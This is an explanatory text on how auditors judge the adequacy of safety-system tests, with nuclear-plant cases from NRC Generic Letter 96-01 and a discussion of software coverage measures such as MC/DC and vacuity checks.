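A language model could help the auditor choose a sample by reading all 200 requirements and their tests and flagging the suspicious ones. How far the auditor can trust those flags depends on what has been measured about the model's performance.

Matching tests to requirements is the easier task. A researcher can hide the links engineers recorded and count how many the model restores. But a perfect score would only mean that the model reproduced the engineers' links, including any to poor tests. The two reverser tests would be easy to match because they share the words "reversers", "locked" and "ground" with the requirement. The stuck switch appears in neither the requirement nor the tests, so the model would have to find it in the hazard analysis or generate that scenario unprompted.

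Judging whether a test is adequate is the harder task, and measuring how well a model does it requires tests that experts have already judged. Suppose a model flags 8 of the 10 inadequate tests in the example and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 adequate ones. The auditor then reads 27 tests, about 30% of which are inadequate. That is much better than a random sample of 20, which contains one inadequate test on average.

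But two inadequate tests would remain among the 173 that the model didn't flag, and the auditor might now be less inclined to read those 173. If one of the two is the reverser test, the model has made the audit worse. An auditor can reduce this risk by tracing the requirements that address the most serious hazards by hand, whether or not the model flags their tests, and using the model to decide which of the other tests to read.

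In aviation, a developer who wants certification credit for work done by a software tool may first have to put the tool through the FAA's qualification process. An auditor who uses a model only to decide what to read next relies on it much less, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a person still makes every finding.

### What trace reviews miss

There is little public evidence on how many inadequate tests a trace review misses. The FAA's chapters on reviewing software explain how to hold a review but don't estimate that number. Companies and regulators usually don't publish test procedures or review reports. A missed test tends to become public only when investigators go through the records after an accident, and most inadequate tests never lead to one.

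The FAA has shown interest in the wider problem of how engineers define, validate and verify requirements. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) wrote a report for it, through a Boeing company, on safety issues and shortcomings in this process almost two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

A regulator could estimate how many inadequate tests its reviewers miss by having two of them trace the same requirements separately. Suppose the first finds six inadequate tests, the second finds five, and three are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's six. If that reviewer finds half of all inadequate tests, there are about ten in total. Together the reviewers have found eight, so about two remain.

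The estimate assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding a bad test doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both will probably notice a missing signature and both may overlook a stuck switch, especially if they had the same training and work from the same list of questions. Their findings will then overlap more than the estimate assumes, and the estimate of what they missed will be too low. Pairing a software specialist with someone who knows the hazard analysis would make the estimate more reliable and probably uncover more bad tests.

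## How do auditors find the parts of a system that no procedure tests?

A trace review starts from a requirement, so it works best on existing tests. An auditor can find the untested parts of a system by starting from the design instead. For an electrical safety system, the auditor marks every part on the circuit drawings that a test procedure exercises, then looks at what remains unmarked.

In January 1996 the NRC asked every American nuclear plant to make this comparison for its most important safety circuits. It had been warning plants about untested circuits since 1988. The NRC acknowledged that the gaps were probably small, so this case is useful for judging whether the method is worth the effort.

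### Marking the drawing

The invented standby pump from earlier has to start on low water level or high pressure. Suppose each sensor operates a relay (an electrically controlled switch) whose contact closes to pass the signal on. Current from either contact runs through a cable to the switchgear, where a breaker closes and starts the pump. An interlock prevents the start if the pump's supply valve is shut, so that the pump doesn't run dry.

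The plant splits the test in two. In the sensor test, instrument technicians send a false signal from each sensor in turn and check that its relay moves. In the pump test, electricians attach a jumper (a temporary wire) at the switchgear to imitate the signal from the contacts, and check that the pump starts.

| Part of the circuit | Sensor test | Pump test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sensors and relays | tested | not used |
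| relay contacts | not checked | replaced by the jumper |
| cable to the switchgear | not used | replaced by the jumper |
| interlock | not used | valve open, so nothing to block |
| breaker and pump | not used | tested |

The contacts, the cable and the interlock are all blank on the marked drawing, though someone who read only the titles of the two procedures would think they covered everything from sensor to pump.

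The auditor should mark a part only if the test would have failed with that part broken. The pump's original test turned both signals on together and would have passed with either contact broken, so the auditor should mark neither contact. The interlock should be marked only if a tester shuts the valve, tries to start the pump and confirms that it stays off.

### Why the joins get missed

Plants have good reasons to test safety systems in segments. *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* (Lochbaum, 2014) describes a backup system that stops the chain reaction by pumping a boron solution into the reactor. To keep that solution out of the reactor during routine tests, workers run the pump in a loop from a small test tank. They test the control circuit and the valves into the reactor separately.

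Lochbaum points out that successful tests from A to B, B to C and C to D don't always show that the system can get from A to D. The tests may leave a small gap between them, like the two tests of the standby pump. A test may also begin with a manual step that does the job of the preceding part.

Plants can close these gaps by overlapping the segments, so each test starts before the point where the previous one ends. For the standby pump, the electricians could leave out the jumper, operate one relay at a time and let its contact start the pump. Both tests would then include the relays, and the pump test would also cover the contacts and the cable. The interlock would still need its own test with the valve shut.

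### Six warnings

The first warning was the NRC's *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems* (1988), about the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The plant's staff tested two emergency cooling systems in two phases. They isolated or blocked certain relay contacts in the first phase, while testing the relay, and bypassed the same contacts in the second. They therefore never tested the contacts, although a broken one could have disabled either system.

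In November 1991, inspectors found a different gap at the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois. The plant's safety equipment normally gets its power from the grid through a shared connection called a bus. If the voltage fails, relays should open the breaker between the bus and the grid so that an emergency diesel generator can take over. LaSalle's staff simulated a power failure by opening that breaker by hand, so they never showed that the relays could open it, according to the NRC's *Inadequate Testing of Emergency Bus Undervoltage Logic Circuitry* (1992). If the breaker had stayed closed in a real power failure, the generator could not have connected to the bus automatically.

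LaSalle's owner then found that it had tested its Byron and Braidwood plants in a similar way. The circuits at all three plants passed once staff tested them properly.

The NRC issued three more notices between 1991 and 1993, on diesel generators, manual shutdown switches and the circuits that start emergency systems. A sixth notice, in March 1995, named Cooper, Fermi 2, Waterford 3, Grand Gulf and both units of Arkansas Nuclear One.

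The 1988 and 1992 notices did not require plants to take any specific action or reply, which may help explain why the problem continued. Consumers Power wrote in its *Reply to Notice of Violation* (1995) that staff at its Palisades plant in Michigan tended to give such notices "only a cursory review" and assume that their own tests were valid.

### Fermi 2

The main example in the NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), also called Generic Letter 96-01, is the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan. In July 1994 its owner, Detroit Edison, was reviewing the tests of pumps that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown. One procedure covered the electrical equipment and another covered the instruments and control logic, but neither tested the conductors connecting the two. The procedures also didn't check that a breaker would stay open when the voltage on the bus was too low.

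The company kept looking and in September found problems like those in the pump example. The emergency cooling logic could start a diesel generator by several routes, but nobody had tested each route separately. Two different signals could also start the cooling water for emergency equipment, and the tests didn't distinguish between them. Some acceptance criteria allowed results outside the limits in the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating rules in its licence.

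By the end of November, Detroit Edison had found deficiencies in the tests of many other systems, including the one that shuts down the reactor. It corrected the procedures, began making drawings that showed where tests overlapped, and trained the people who wrote and reviewed procedures. The NRC issued a notice of violation.

The company that ran the Fermi 2 nuclear plant had known for years that its tests could miss parts of a system. According to the timeline in *Futility at the Utility* (Lochbaum, 2007), an NRC inspector reported in October 1987 that the tests of two emergency cooling systems didn't overlap enough to cover either system completely. In February 1988 the company shut down the reactor because it had never tested how the diesel generators' controls responded when voltage was low but hadn't been lost completely.

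Detroit Edison reviewed its testing programme in 1986. According to a report the company sent to the NRC during the review, the reviewers checked that the requirements appeared in procedures and on the schedule, but they checked whether the steps were adequate only in selected procedures. In 1997 the company was still describing the review as a "100% verification" of the testing requirements. A review like this can cover every requirement without anyone comparing a procedure with a drawing.

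### What the NRC asked for

In the 1996 letter, the NRC asked plants to compare their test procedures with the electrical schematics and logic diagrams for the circuits that shut down the reactor, those that start the emergency systems, and those that disconnect and reconnect equipment when a diesel generator takes over. The NRC listed places where gaps were likely, including parallel paths, interlocks, bypasses, relay contacts and control switches.

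Plants then had to correct any incomplete procedures, or apply to change their technical specifications if they could justify leaving something untested. The NRC wanted each plant to finish this work before restarting from the first refuelling outage that began at least a year after the letter. It also told plants to run a full functional test after modifying a safety circuit, because a routine test might not cover the change.

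In its draft, *Proposed Generic Communication Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1995), the NRC had proposed a shorter deadline. It also said it might use discretion in enforcing the rules against violations that plants discovered during the review, to encourage effective reviews. This was sensible, because a company that expects a penalty for every gap has a reason not to search thoroughly. The final letter contains no such offer.

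Little evidence is readily available about what the plants found. An entry in the NRC's document index, *Submits LER 96-003-00 re GL 96-01 testing deficiencies* (2020), lists one utility's report on deficiencies it found in response to the letter. The utility expected to report more by the end of June 1997. The NRC doesn't seem to have published an industry total, so it is hard to know how many gaps the reviews exposed or how many of them concealed broken equipment.

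### Did the procedures satisfy the wording?

The NRC took enforcement action in many of these cases because the incomplete tests had breached the technical specifications as written. It normally has to analyse costs and benefits before imposing a new demand on existing plants, but it issued the letter without the full analysis because it was asking them to meet requirements they already had.

The breach at Duane Arnold is hard to dispute, because the plant's technical specifications required a test of "all relays and contacts" and its staff had apparently taken this to exclude relay contacts.

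The LaSalle case is less clear-cut. The plant's technical specifications required staff to simulate a loss of grid power and verify that the emergency buses lost power. Staff opened the breaker by hand and the buses lost power, so they could argue that they had done both. But the test showed only that a bus loses power when someone disconnects it, whereas in an accident the relays would have to disconnect it automatically.

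In many of these cases, the procedure left out a test that the requirement already covered, so an auditor doesn't need to appeal to an unwritten purpose. The drawing turns a phrase such as "all relays and contacts" into a list that the auditor can check. If a plant has left out a contact, the auditor can point to that contact instead of arguing about what the engineers meant by "all".

### Were the gaps worth closing?

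The NRC thought it likely that incomplete tests had left out "only very small portions of the circuit". In most cases, the circuits worked when plants tested them properly. The NRC knew of no case in which one of these gaps had made a safety system unavailable during an event that required it. It estimated that each response to the letter would take an average of 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

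A small gap in testing can matter a lot because one bad connection can disable a whole function. At Palisades, the reactor was supposed to shut down automatically on high pressure in the containment building. In 1992 the plant replaced the circuits that shut down the reactor, and an engineer used an outdated wiring list from the manufacturer. The plant's original design did not have the high-pressure shutdown, and the list still included a bypass around that part of the circuit. The new circuit boards therefore had a connection that let current flow around the contacts for this shutdown signal.

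The manufacturer's factory test should have revealed the bypass, but the test procedure contained errors and the company assumed that the test rig was also wired incorrectly. The plant then relied on its monthly test, which confirmed that the contacts opened but not that the current stopped. As a result, this automatic shutdown didn't work whenever it was required between April 1992 and May 1995. The fault affected all four channels, so the backups didn't help. The plant discovered it in July 1995 while testing another design change.

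Consumers Power conceded that the monthly test did "not fully meet the intent" of the technical specifications. An auditor couldn't have found the accidental bypass by reading the drawings, because correct drawings would not have included it. But marking the tested parts on the drawings would have shown that no test covered the signal's path from the contacts into the rest of the shutdown logic. A test of that connection would have exposed the bypass.

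This is consistent with the NRC's statement about past events, since a fault can last three years without an accident exposing it. But the statement is only weak evidence that untested circuits would have worked, because plants rarely need these systems in an emergency.

Work at Palisades in 1995 also shows roughly how small the gaps could be. Workers replaced connector blocks with more than 2,500 pins in the system that shuts down the reactor. An independent evaluation found that the tests after this work had not verified functions using 2% of the pins (about 50) and had not thoroughly tested another 9%. A new test later confirmed that the system worked.

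The NRC acted despite its doubts because a fault in an untested part could remain hidden for a long time, and operators might then have to start equipment by hand during an accident, when they could make mistakes. The analyses that supported each plant's licence also assumed that the circuits met the technical specifications. The NRC was most concerned about the system that shuts down the reactor, because risk studies showed that its failure was a dominant contributor to possible core damage. It considered the circuits that start emergency cooling a lesser contributor.

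The NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety disagreed with the letter because, although it saw a need to deal with the problem, it thought existing inspection programmes were a better way to do it (Seale, 1995, *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"*). The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had also offered to help develop a more effective approach. Two committee members, Thomas Kress and William Shack, added that they found the letter reasonable and wanted the NRC to issue it.

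Inspections had a mixed record. An inspection of electrical systems caught the problem at LaSalle in 1991. A similar inspection at Fermi 2 that summer lasted a month and included the test procedures, but the gaps in the low-voltage tests weren't found until 1994. An inspector's sample of a few procedures also can't replace a comparison that takes 2,000 hours.

The letter seems justified for the circuits that shut down the reactor, where the possible consequences were most serious and Palisades had shown that a routine test could miss a disabled function. It is harder to justify for the other circuits without knowing how many faults the reviews found.

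### What a fully marked drawing can miss

An auditor can mark a part as tested even though the test has the wrong acceptance criterion. At Fermi 2, relays were supposed to start a diesel generator if the voltage on a bus stayed too low for 44 seconds. In August 1986 the NRC approved the company's request to raise the limit for one set of buses from 3,702 to 3,952 volts, because the lower limit did not adequately protect equipment from damage. But the company didn't update the test procedure, so for 20 years a relay set to respond at 3,800 volts would have passed.

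According to Lochbaum, an NRC inspector questioned the mismatch in August 2006. The company's 1994 review had missed it, although it found other acceptance criteria outside the permitted limits. Technicians were testing the relay regularly, so it would have had a mark on the drawing. The auditor therefore has to compare the numbers as well as the connections.

An auditor also can't use the drawing to test a function that the design lacks. On 30 January 2012, a conductor broke outside Unit 2 at Byron, one of the plants that had corrected its tests after the problem at LaSalle. The grid supplied power through three conductors, called phases A, B and C, and the plant lost phase C. The NRC's *Design Vulnerability in Electric Power System* (2012) explains why the plant didn't switch to its diesel generators automatically.

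Each emergency bus had two relays, one monitoring the voltage between phases A and B and the other between B and C. The plant would disconnect the bus from the grid only if both relays detected low voltage. Because the voltage between A and B remained normal, only one relay responded. The buses stayed connected to the faulty supply, and several pieces of safety equipment overloaded and shut off. About eight minutes after the reactor shut down, the operators worked out what had happened and opened the breakers by hand. The buses then lost all voltage, and the diesel generators started automatically.

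The relays had worked as designed. Even if an auditor had marked every wire and contact in the circuit and Byron had passed every test, the plant would still have had no automatic response to the loss of a single phase.

Other plants had the same weakness. In a question to the NRC, an industry representative said that most of the industry had probably not designed plants to detect and respond automatically to a single broken phase. The NRC asked plants for information about their designs in July 2012 and closed the matter in March 2023, after concluding that the plants had adequately addressed any potential effect on safety.

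Routine tests had also missed broken phases. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, a conductor in a backup supply was broken for 26 days in 2007 before anyone noticed. The plant's test measured the voltage between phases, but the two working phases induced a voltage in the broken one, so the readings didn't reveal the fault. At FitzPatrick in New York, a similar fault went unnoticed for about three weeks in 2005 because the test recorded voltage but not the current in each phase. The plant added a current measurement to its procedure.

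To find a missing function, the auditor has to start from the hazard, as in a trace review. For each way the power supply could fail, the auditor looks for the part of the circuit that should respond. At Byron, an auditor who did this for a broken phase C would have found one relay that responded and another that prevented the plant from acting on that response.

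## What can coverage measures show about a set of tests?

Coverage is the percentage of a stated set of items that the tests exercise. For software, a coverage tool records which parts of the program run during the tests. The items can be requirements, lines of code or the conditions inside a line of code, so "100% coverage" can describe very thorough tests or very weak ones.

Suppose a computer now controls the standby pump instead of relays. The program reads two signals, A for low water level and B for high pressure, and starts the pump if "A or B" is true. Each pair below gives A and then B, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so (1,0) means low level with normal pressure.

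### Counting requirements, statements, decisions and conditions

Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that the tests verify. The pump has only one requirement, so its original test, with both signals on, gives 100% coverage on a simple count. The aviation standard DO-178B requires more, including tests with abnormal inputs, but Hayhurst and colleagues warn that full requirements coverage doesn't guarantee a thorough test. The requirements may not describe everything the program does, and tests based on them can miss code that doesn't implement any requirement.

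Engineers therefore also measure structural coverage, which is the share of the code's structure that those tests exercise. A decision is an expression that comes out true or false, such as "A or B". A condition is a part of it with no "and" or "or" inside, such as A. The main measures, from weakest to strongest, are:

- Statement coverage: every statement in the program runs at least once. For "if A or B then start the pump", the single test (1,1) is enough.
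- Decision coverage: every decision comes out true at least once and false at least once. The tests (1,0) and (0,0) achieve this.
- Condition/decision coverage: every condition must also take both values. The tests (1,1) and (0,0) achieve this.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome independently. The tests (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) achieve this.

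The full definitions of decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program.

To see why the differences matter, compare the correct program with three faulty ones.

| Level, pressure | Correct: A or B | Ignores pressure: A | Needs both: A and B | Either but not both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | off | off | off | off |
| (1,0) | starts | starts | off | starts |
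| (0,1) | starts | off | off | starts |
| (1,1) | starts | starts | starts | off |

With the tests (1,1) and (0,0), the pump starts once and stays off once, and each signal takes both values. But both signals change together, so nobody can tell which one started the pump. The program that ignores pressure and the program that needs both signals each pass both tests.

The MC/DC tests change one signal at a time. Between (0,0) and (1,0), only the level changes and the pump goes from off to on, so the level alone can turn the pump on. The tests (0,0) and (0,1) show the same for pressure. Both of those faulty programs fail at (0,1).

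The program in the last column passes all three MC/DC tests, although it would leave the pump off whenever both signals arrived, as they easily could after a large pipe break. The program uses "exclusive or" instead of "or", a programming mistake that Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The pump's original test, with both signals on, would have caught it. With only two signals, it makes sense to run all four combinations.

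### Why engineers don't test every combination

A decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations. In an exercise from Hayhurst and colleagues, a decision has 36 inputs, and testing every combination at 100 per second would take nearly 22 years. MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, or 37 for this decision.

Such large decisions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of airborne equipment from 1995. Around 81% had a single condition, and two expressions had 36 or more. Decision coverage and MC/DC require the same tests for a single condition, so MC/DC is the stronger measure only for the remaining fifth.

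DO-178B requires stricter coverage for software whose failure would be more dangerous. It requires MC/DC only for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Level B requires decision coverage, and level C requires statement coverage. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, more than 75% of respondents called MC/DC difficult to achieve, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

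### Faults that pass MC/DC

The correct rule, including the pump's interlock, is "valve open and (low level or high pressure)". A programmer might misplace the brackets and write "(valve open and low level) or high pressure", which would let high pressure start the pump even when the valve is shut.

| Valve | Level | Pressure | Correct program | Misplaced brackets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
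| open | low | normal | starts | starts |
| open | normal | normal | off | off |
| open | normal | high | starts | starts |
| shut | low | normal | off | off |

Hayhurst and Veerhusen show that four tests of this form achieve MC/DC for both versions of the rule, and both versions pass all four. The tests omit the case where pressure is high and the valve is shut. In their analysis, MC/DC tests were better at catching a wrong operator or a wrong signal than a wrong grouping.

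MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the program. Suppose "low" means below −113 inches, and the testers try −200 and −20. The condition is true once and false once, which is all that MC/DC requires. A program with the limit at −150 would pass, although it would start the pump much too late. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing a comparison like this slightly above the limit, slightly below it and exactly on it.

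A coverage tool may also count code as covered when nobody checked what it did, for example when a test looks only at a message on a display. Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues describe a stricter measure, checked coverage, which counts a statement only if it contributes to a result that the test checks. Under the official explanation of DO-178B, code likewise counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it.

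### When a test never triggers the rule

Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. Suppose maintenance staff can switch on a bypass that blocks automatic starts, and the requirement says "when the bypass is off and the level is low, the pump starts within 10 seconds". If the testers leave the bypass on in every test, no result can violate this rule. In the notation of temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, the rule is:

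G((¬bypass ∧ low) → F≤10 start)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". F≤10 means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". An "if … then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. With the bypass on, the "if" part is false, so the whole statement is true whatever the pump does.

Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying the security of chip designs, gives the example of a system that must eventually grant every request. If nobody ever sends a request, the system meets that rule vacuously.

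Engineers who use formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of a system against a formula, have a simple test for this. They replace one part of the formula with "true" and then with "false", and see whether the result changes. In the pump's test records, replacing "F≤10 start" with "true" gives a formula that always holds. Replacing it with "false" gives:

G((¬bypass ∧ low) → false)

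In this changed version, the bypass is never off while the level is low. This also holds in every test, so the pump's behaviour did not affect the result.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers, the programs that do formal verification, now include vacuity checks as standard. It finds no equivalent for the handwritten tests that decide whether an AI agent's work is acceptable. An auditor can still do the check by hand, by reading the "if" part of each requirement and looking for a test in which that condition was true.

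### 293 requirements and almost no MC/DC

In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (2006), Whalen, Rajan and colleagues measured how much difference such checks make. They used a close-to-production model of a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired values and issues steering commands. The system had 293 requirements, which engineers had already translated into temporal logic.

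One requirement was that certain guidance cues, if off, should appear when the autopilot was engaged. A test that leaves the autopilot off throughout satisfies this requirement but provides almost no information about the system.

The researchers had a model checker generate three sets of tests. To get each test, they claimed that no run of the model could meet a particular coverage goal, and the model checker looked for a run that proved them wrong. The goals were:

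- Requirements coverage: one run that satisfies each requirement.
- Antecedent coverage: a run that satisfies the requirement and makes its "if" part true at least once. For a rule of the form G(A → B), the goal is G(A → B) ∧ F(A), where F(A) means that A is true at some point.
- Unique first cause coverage: runs that show each condition in the requirement affecting whether it holds. This applies the idea of MC/DC to the requirement instead of the code.

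They then ran the tests and measured how much of the model each set exercised.

| | Requirements coverage | Antecedent coverage | Unique first cause coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Transitions exercised in the model | 32% | 90% | 99% |
| Decision coverage of the model | 46% | 86% | 83% |
| MC/DC of the model | 0.3% | 24% | 54% |

In the first set, every requirement had a passing test, yet the tests achieved almost no MC/DC. The model checker had typically found the easiest run, in which the requirement's "if" part was false. A human tester would rarely write so many useless tests, so this is close to a worst case. But someone who counts only requirements with passing tests would give all three sets the same score.

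The set of antecedent tests was no larger than the first set, but it exercised nearly three times as many transitions. Asking for one test that triggers each requirement therefore looks like a good use of an auditor's limited time.

Unique first cause coverage goes further. For the pump rule, treating "starts within 10 seconds" as one condition, it would call for three tests:

1. The bypass is off, the level is low and the pump starts.
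2. The bypass is on, the level is low and the pump doesn't start.
3. The bypass is off, the level is normal and the pump doesn't start.

A pump that runs all the time would satisfy the requirement but could never produce the results in tests 2 and 3. Something similar happened in the flight guidance study, where 172 of 887 goals were impossible to meet because the condition in question made no difference to whether the requirement held. Whalen and colleagues could explain many of these by design choices that, like the pump, did more than the requirement asked. They still called the number "startling", and it revealed several weaknesses in the requirements that they hadn't known about.

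A vacuous result is worth investigating, but it may be a false alarm. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuous result as a problem, and that some thorough checks take a long time to run.

Even the strongest of the three test sets reached only 54% MC/DC, partly because of how engineers had worded the requirements. One required the system to be active "when the FGS [flight guidance system] is in independent mode". The model defined independent mode by a combination of six inputs, but the requirement treated it as a single condition, so the tests did not have to exercise the combination. When the researchers added a requirement defining independent mode, it led to 13 more tests.

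### What counts as a decision?

A coverage rule is itself a requirement, so people can satisfy its wording and miss its purpose. Much of the trouble with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) has come from the word "decision".

Suppose the pump's programmer spreads the logic over three lines:

1. demand := low level or high pressure
2. start := demand and valve open
3. if start then run the pump

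DO-178B defines a decision as a Boolean expression, one that is either true or false, so all three lines contain decisions. But many software engineers learned to think of a decision as a branch point, where the program can take different paths, and only line 3 is a branch point.

CAST's *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002), a position paper by software specialists from American, European and Canadian certification authorities, compares the two readings. If only branch points count, "start" has to be true once and false once, so two tests would be enough for the pump, one with both signals on and the valve open, and one with everything off. On the literal reading, testers must also show the separate effects of level, pressure, demand and the valve.

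CAST preferred the literal reading because, under the looser one, programmers could avoid most of the testing by moving all their complicated logic out of the branch points. Some people in the industry believed that the looser meaning was the intended one, and even members of the committee that wrote the standard disagreed. An appeal to intent would have meant less testing. The paper is not official policy, and it allows a developer to propose branch coverage instead of decision coverage, though not instead of MC/DC, if the authority agrees and the developer has safeguards against abuse.

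CAST claimed that MC/DC, read literally, deals with logic however programmers distribute it. That seems too strong. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example that fits the pump's first two lines:

| Level | Pressure | Valve | Pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | normal | open | starts |
| normal | high | shut | off |
| normal | normal | open | off |

These tests achieve MC/DC for line 1 and for line 2 separately. But the only test with high pressure has the valve shut, so high pressure never starts the pump in these tests. A program that ignored the pressure signal would pass all three, unless the testers also checked the intermediate value "demand". If the programmer had written the logic as one expression, MC/DC would have required a test with high pressure alone and the valve open. An auditor should therefore ask for tests that check each signal's effect on the pump, however the code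 is laid out.

New programming languages create a different problem. Engineers want to use Rust in safety-critical systems, and its programs rely heavily on pattern matching, which compares a piece of data with a template. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the template requires a list of three items, with a value in the first, nothing in the second, and a value of at least 1 in the third. The program makes five separate checks, but the code contains no "and".

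Zaeske and colleagues argue that this template doesn't fit the literal definition of a decision in DO-178C, the standard's current version. They would still count it as one because it controls what the program does and replaces logic that a programmer in another language would write out. A tester who only showed the template matching once and failing once could miss a mistake in four of the five checks. MC/DC would require the tester to show that each check affects whether the template matches.

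One proposal is to count a Rust pattern as a decision only if some value of the right type could fail to match it. For example, the range 0 to 255 matches every unsigned 8-bit number, so it isn't a decision for that type, but a 32-bit number can fall outside it. A coverage tool can't distinguish these cases from the pattern alone, so it has to do much of the same analysis as a Rust compiler. Banning pattern matching would be simpler, but Rust depends on it too much.

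The literal reading required more testing in CAST's example but would require less in Rust. An auditor who always followed the literal wording, or always followed what someone said the authors meant, would get one of the two cases wrong. It is more useful to ask which reading leaves part of the logic untested, because the measure is meant to reveal untested logic.

### Does higher coverage mean that tests find more faults?

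In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including a database and a library for drawing charts. From each program's existing tests, they drew random sets of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough tests. They drew 1,000 sets of each size, or 31,000 in total. They then made thousands of copies of each program, with one small deliberate change in each copy, and counted how many of the changes each set detected.

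They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, a correlation between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that ranking the test sets by coverage gives almost the same order as ranking them by changes detected. When they ignored the number of tests in a set, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95.

Larger test sets naturally have higher coverage and also detect more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detection always fell. In Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. In Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. They concluded that coverage helps to identify undertested code but is a poor target.

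They also measured how well the tests checked the code they ran, by counting only changes in that code. In the database, sets with higher coverage did slightly worse on this measure (−0.35), because they included tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the changes in it.

These results are not conclusive. The researchers assumed that any change the full set of tests missed was harmless, which excluded up to 35% of the changes in one program. Eight of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had found some relationship between coverage and fault detection that didn't depend on the size of the test set, though it was often weak or appeared only at very high coverage.

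*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, starts from the observation that practitioners usually evaluate one set of tests instead of comparing several for the same program. It found that, across many open-source projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many changes the tests detected, ahead of branch and path coverage. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), a researcher's reply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, stresses that the two had found a strong relationship before they held the number of tests constant.

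The main question is whether it makes sense to compare only sets with the same number of tests. Developers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, so such a comparison leaves out much of the benefit. But if an auditor can learn almost as much from the number of tests alone, coverage is a weak measure of quality. An auditor still needs coverage to find where tests are missing, because the number of tests doesn't show this.

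Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later compared tests chosen for coverage, tests chosen to detect deliberate changes to the program, and random tests. They also proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals represents a given fault. This assessment is closer to an auditor's problem, since an auditor usually worries about a particular failure, such as a pump that fails to respond to high pressure, rather than the average fault in a program.

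### Is MC/DC worth its cost?

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that it made little difference which type of coverage they measured. They suggested that the aviation requirement for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) may therefore add expense without necessarily improving quality. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because they measured a related but stricter criterion, which requires every combination of conditions. Even the programs' full sets of tests reached only 9% to 70% on it. Aviation developers have to reach full MC/DC, and they have to do it with tests based on requirements instead of a random selection of tests.

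An average over a whole program may also hide the benefit of MC/DC. If four-fifths of the decisions in a program have one condition, as in the 1995 avionics count, decision coverage and MC/DC will give similar totals even if MC/DC is much better for the complicated decisions.

There is a little direct evidence in favour of MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite Dupuy and Leveson's study of the software on HETE-2, a scientific satellite. The tests that engineers added to achieve MC/DC found important errors in code that the functional tests hadn't covered. Dupuy and Leveson considered MC/DC relatively expensive, but not significantly more so than weaker coverage. The study examined only one program, so it shows that MC/DC can find important errors but not how often it does.

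### What an auditor can infer

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the tests never ran 40% of the statements, they could not have detected a fault in any of those statements. This holds for every program, whether or not coverage correlates with fault detection.

The auditor still has to find out why the code didn't run. Hayhurst and Veerhusen list four explanations from DO-178B: inadequate tests, inadequate requirements, dead code that serves no purpose, and code that developers have deliberately deactivated. The remedy depends on the explanation. Writing a test from the code would raise the coverage percentage, but it could hide a missing requirement. If the unexecuted code is something like the mechanics' command for opening thrust reversers, the auditor should ask what it could do in flight before anyone writes a test for it.

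Comparing coverage of the requirements with coverage of the program also helps. Whalen and colleagues give three possible explanations for tests that cover the requirements well but the program poorly. The program may do things it shouldn't, some requirements may be missing, or the measure of requirements coverage may be too weak.

An auditor can infer from high coverage that the tests reached most of the program, but not that the program does what people need. If the programmers forgot the high-pressure signal, there is no code for it, so tests that omit the signal could still reach 100% coverage. The auditor has to start from the requirements or the hazard to find that omission, as with the broken phase at Byron.

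The auditor should also ask what the percentage refers to. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement a programmer wrote might cover 75% or less of the instructions that the compiler produces. The last few per cent of a program to be covered can matter most, because code for handling emergencies is often the hardest to run in a test.

When a developer reports full MC/DC, the auditor can pick a few decisions that guard against serious hazards and ask to see, for each condition in them, the two tests that show it changing the outcome. For the pump's high-pressure signal, one test should have the pressure high, the level normal and the valve open, and the other should differ only in the pressure. If the pump starts in the first test and stays off in the second, the developer has shown that the pressure signal can change whether the pump starts, which the original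 procedure never showed.

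## How do auditors check that a test would fail when it should?

At Palisades, an accidental bypass disabled the high-pressure shutdown, but the monthly test kept passing for about three years because it gave the same result with or without the fault. Coverage measures share this weakness, since they show what a test exercised but not whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

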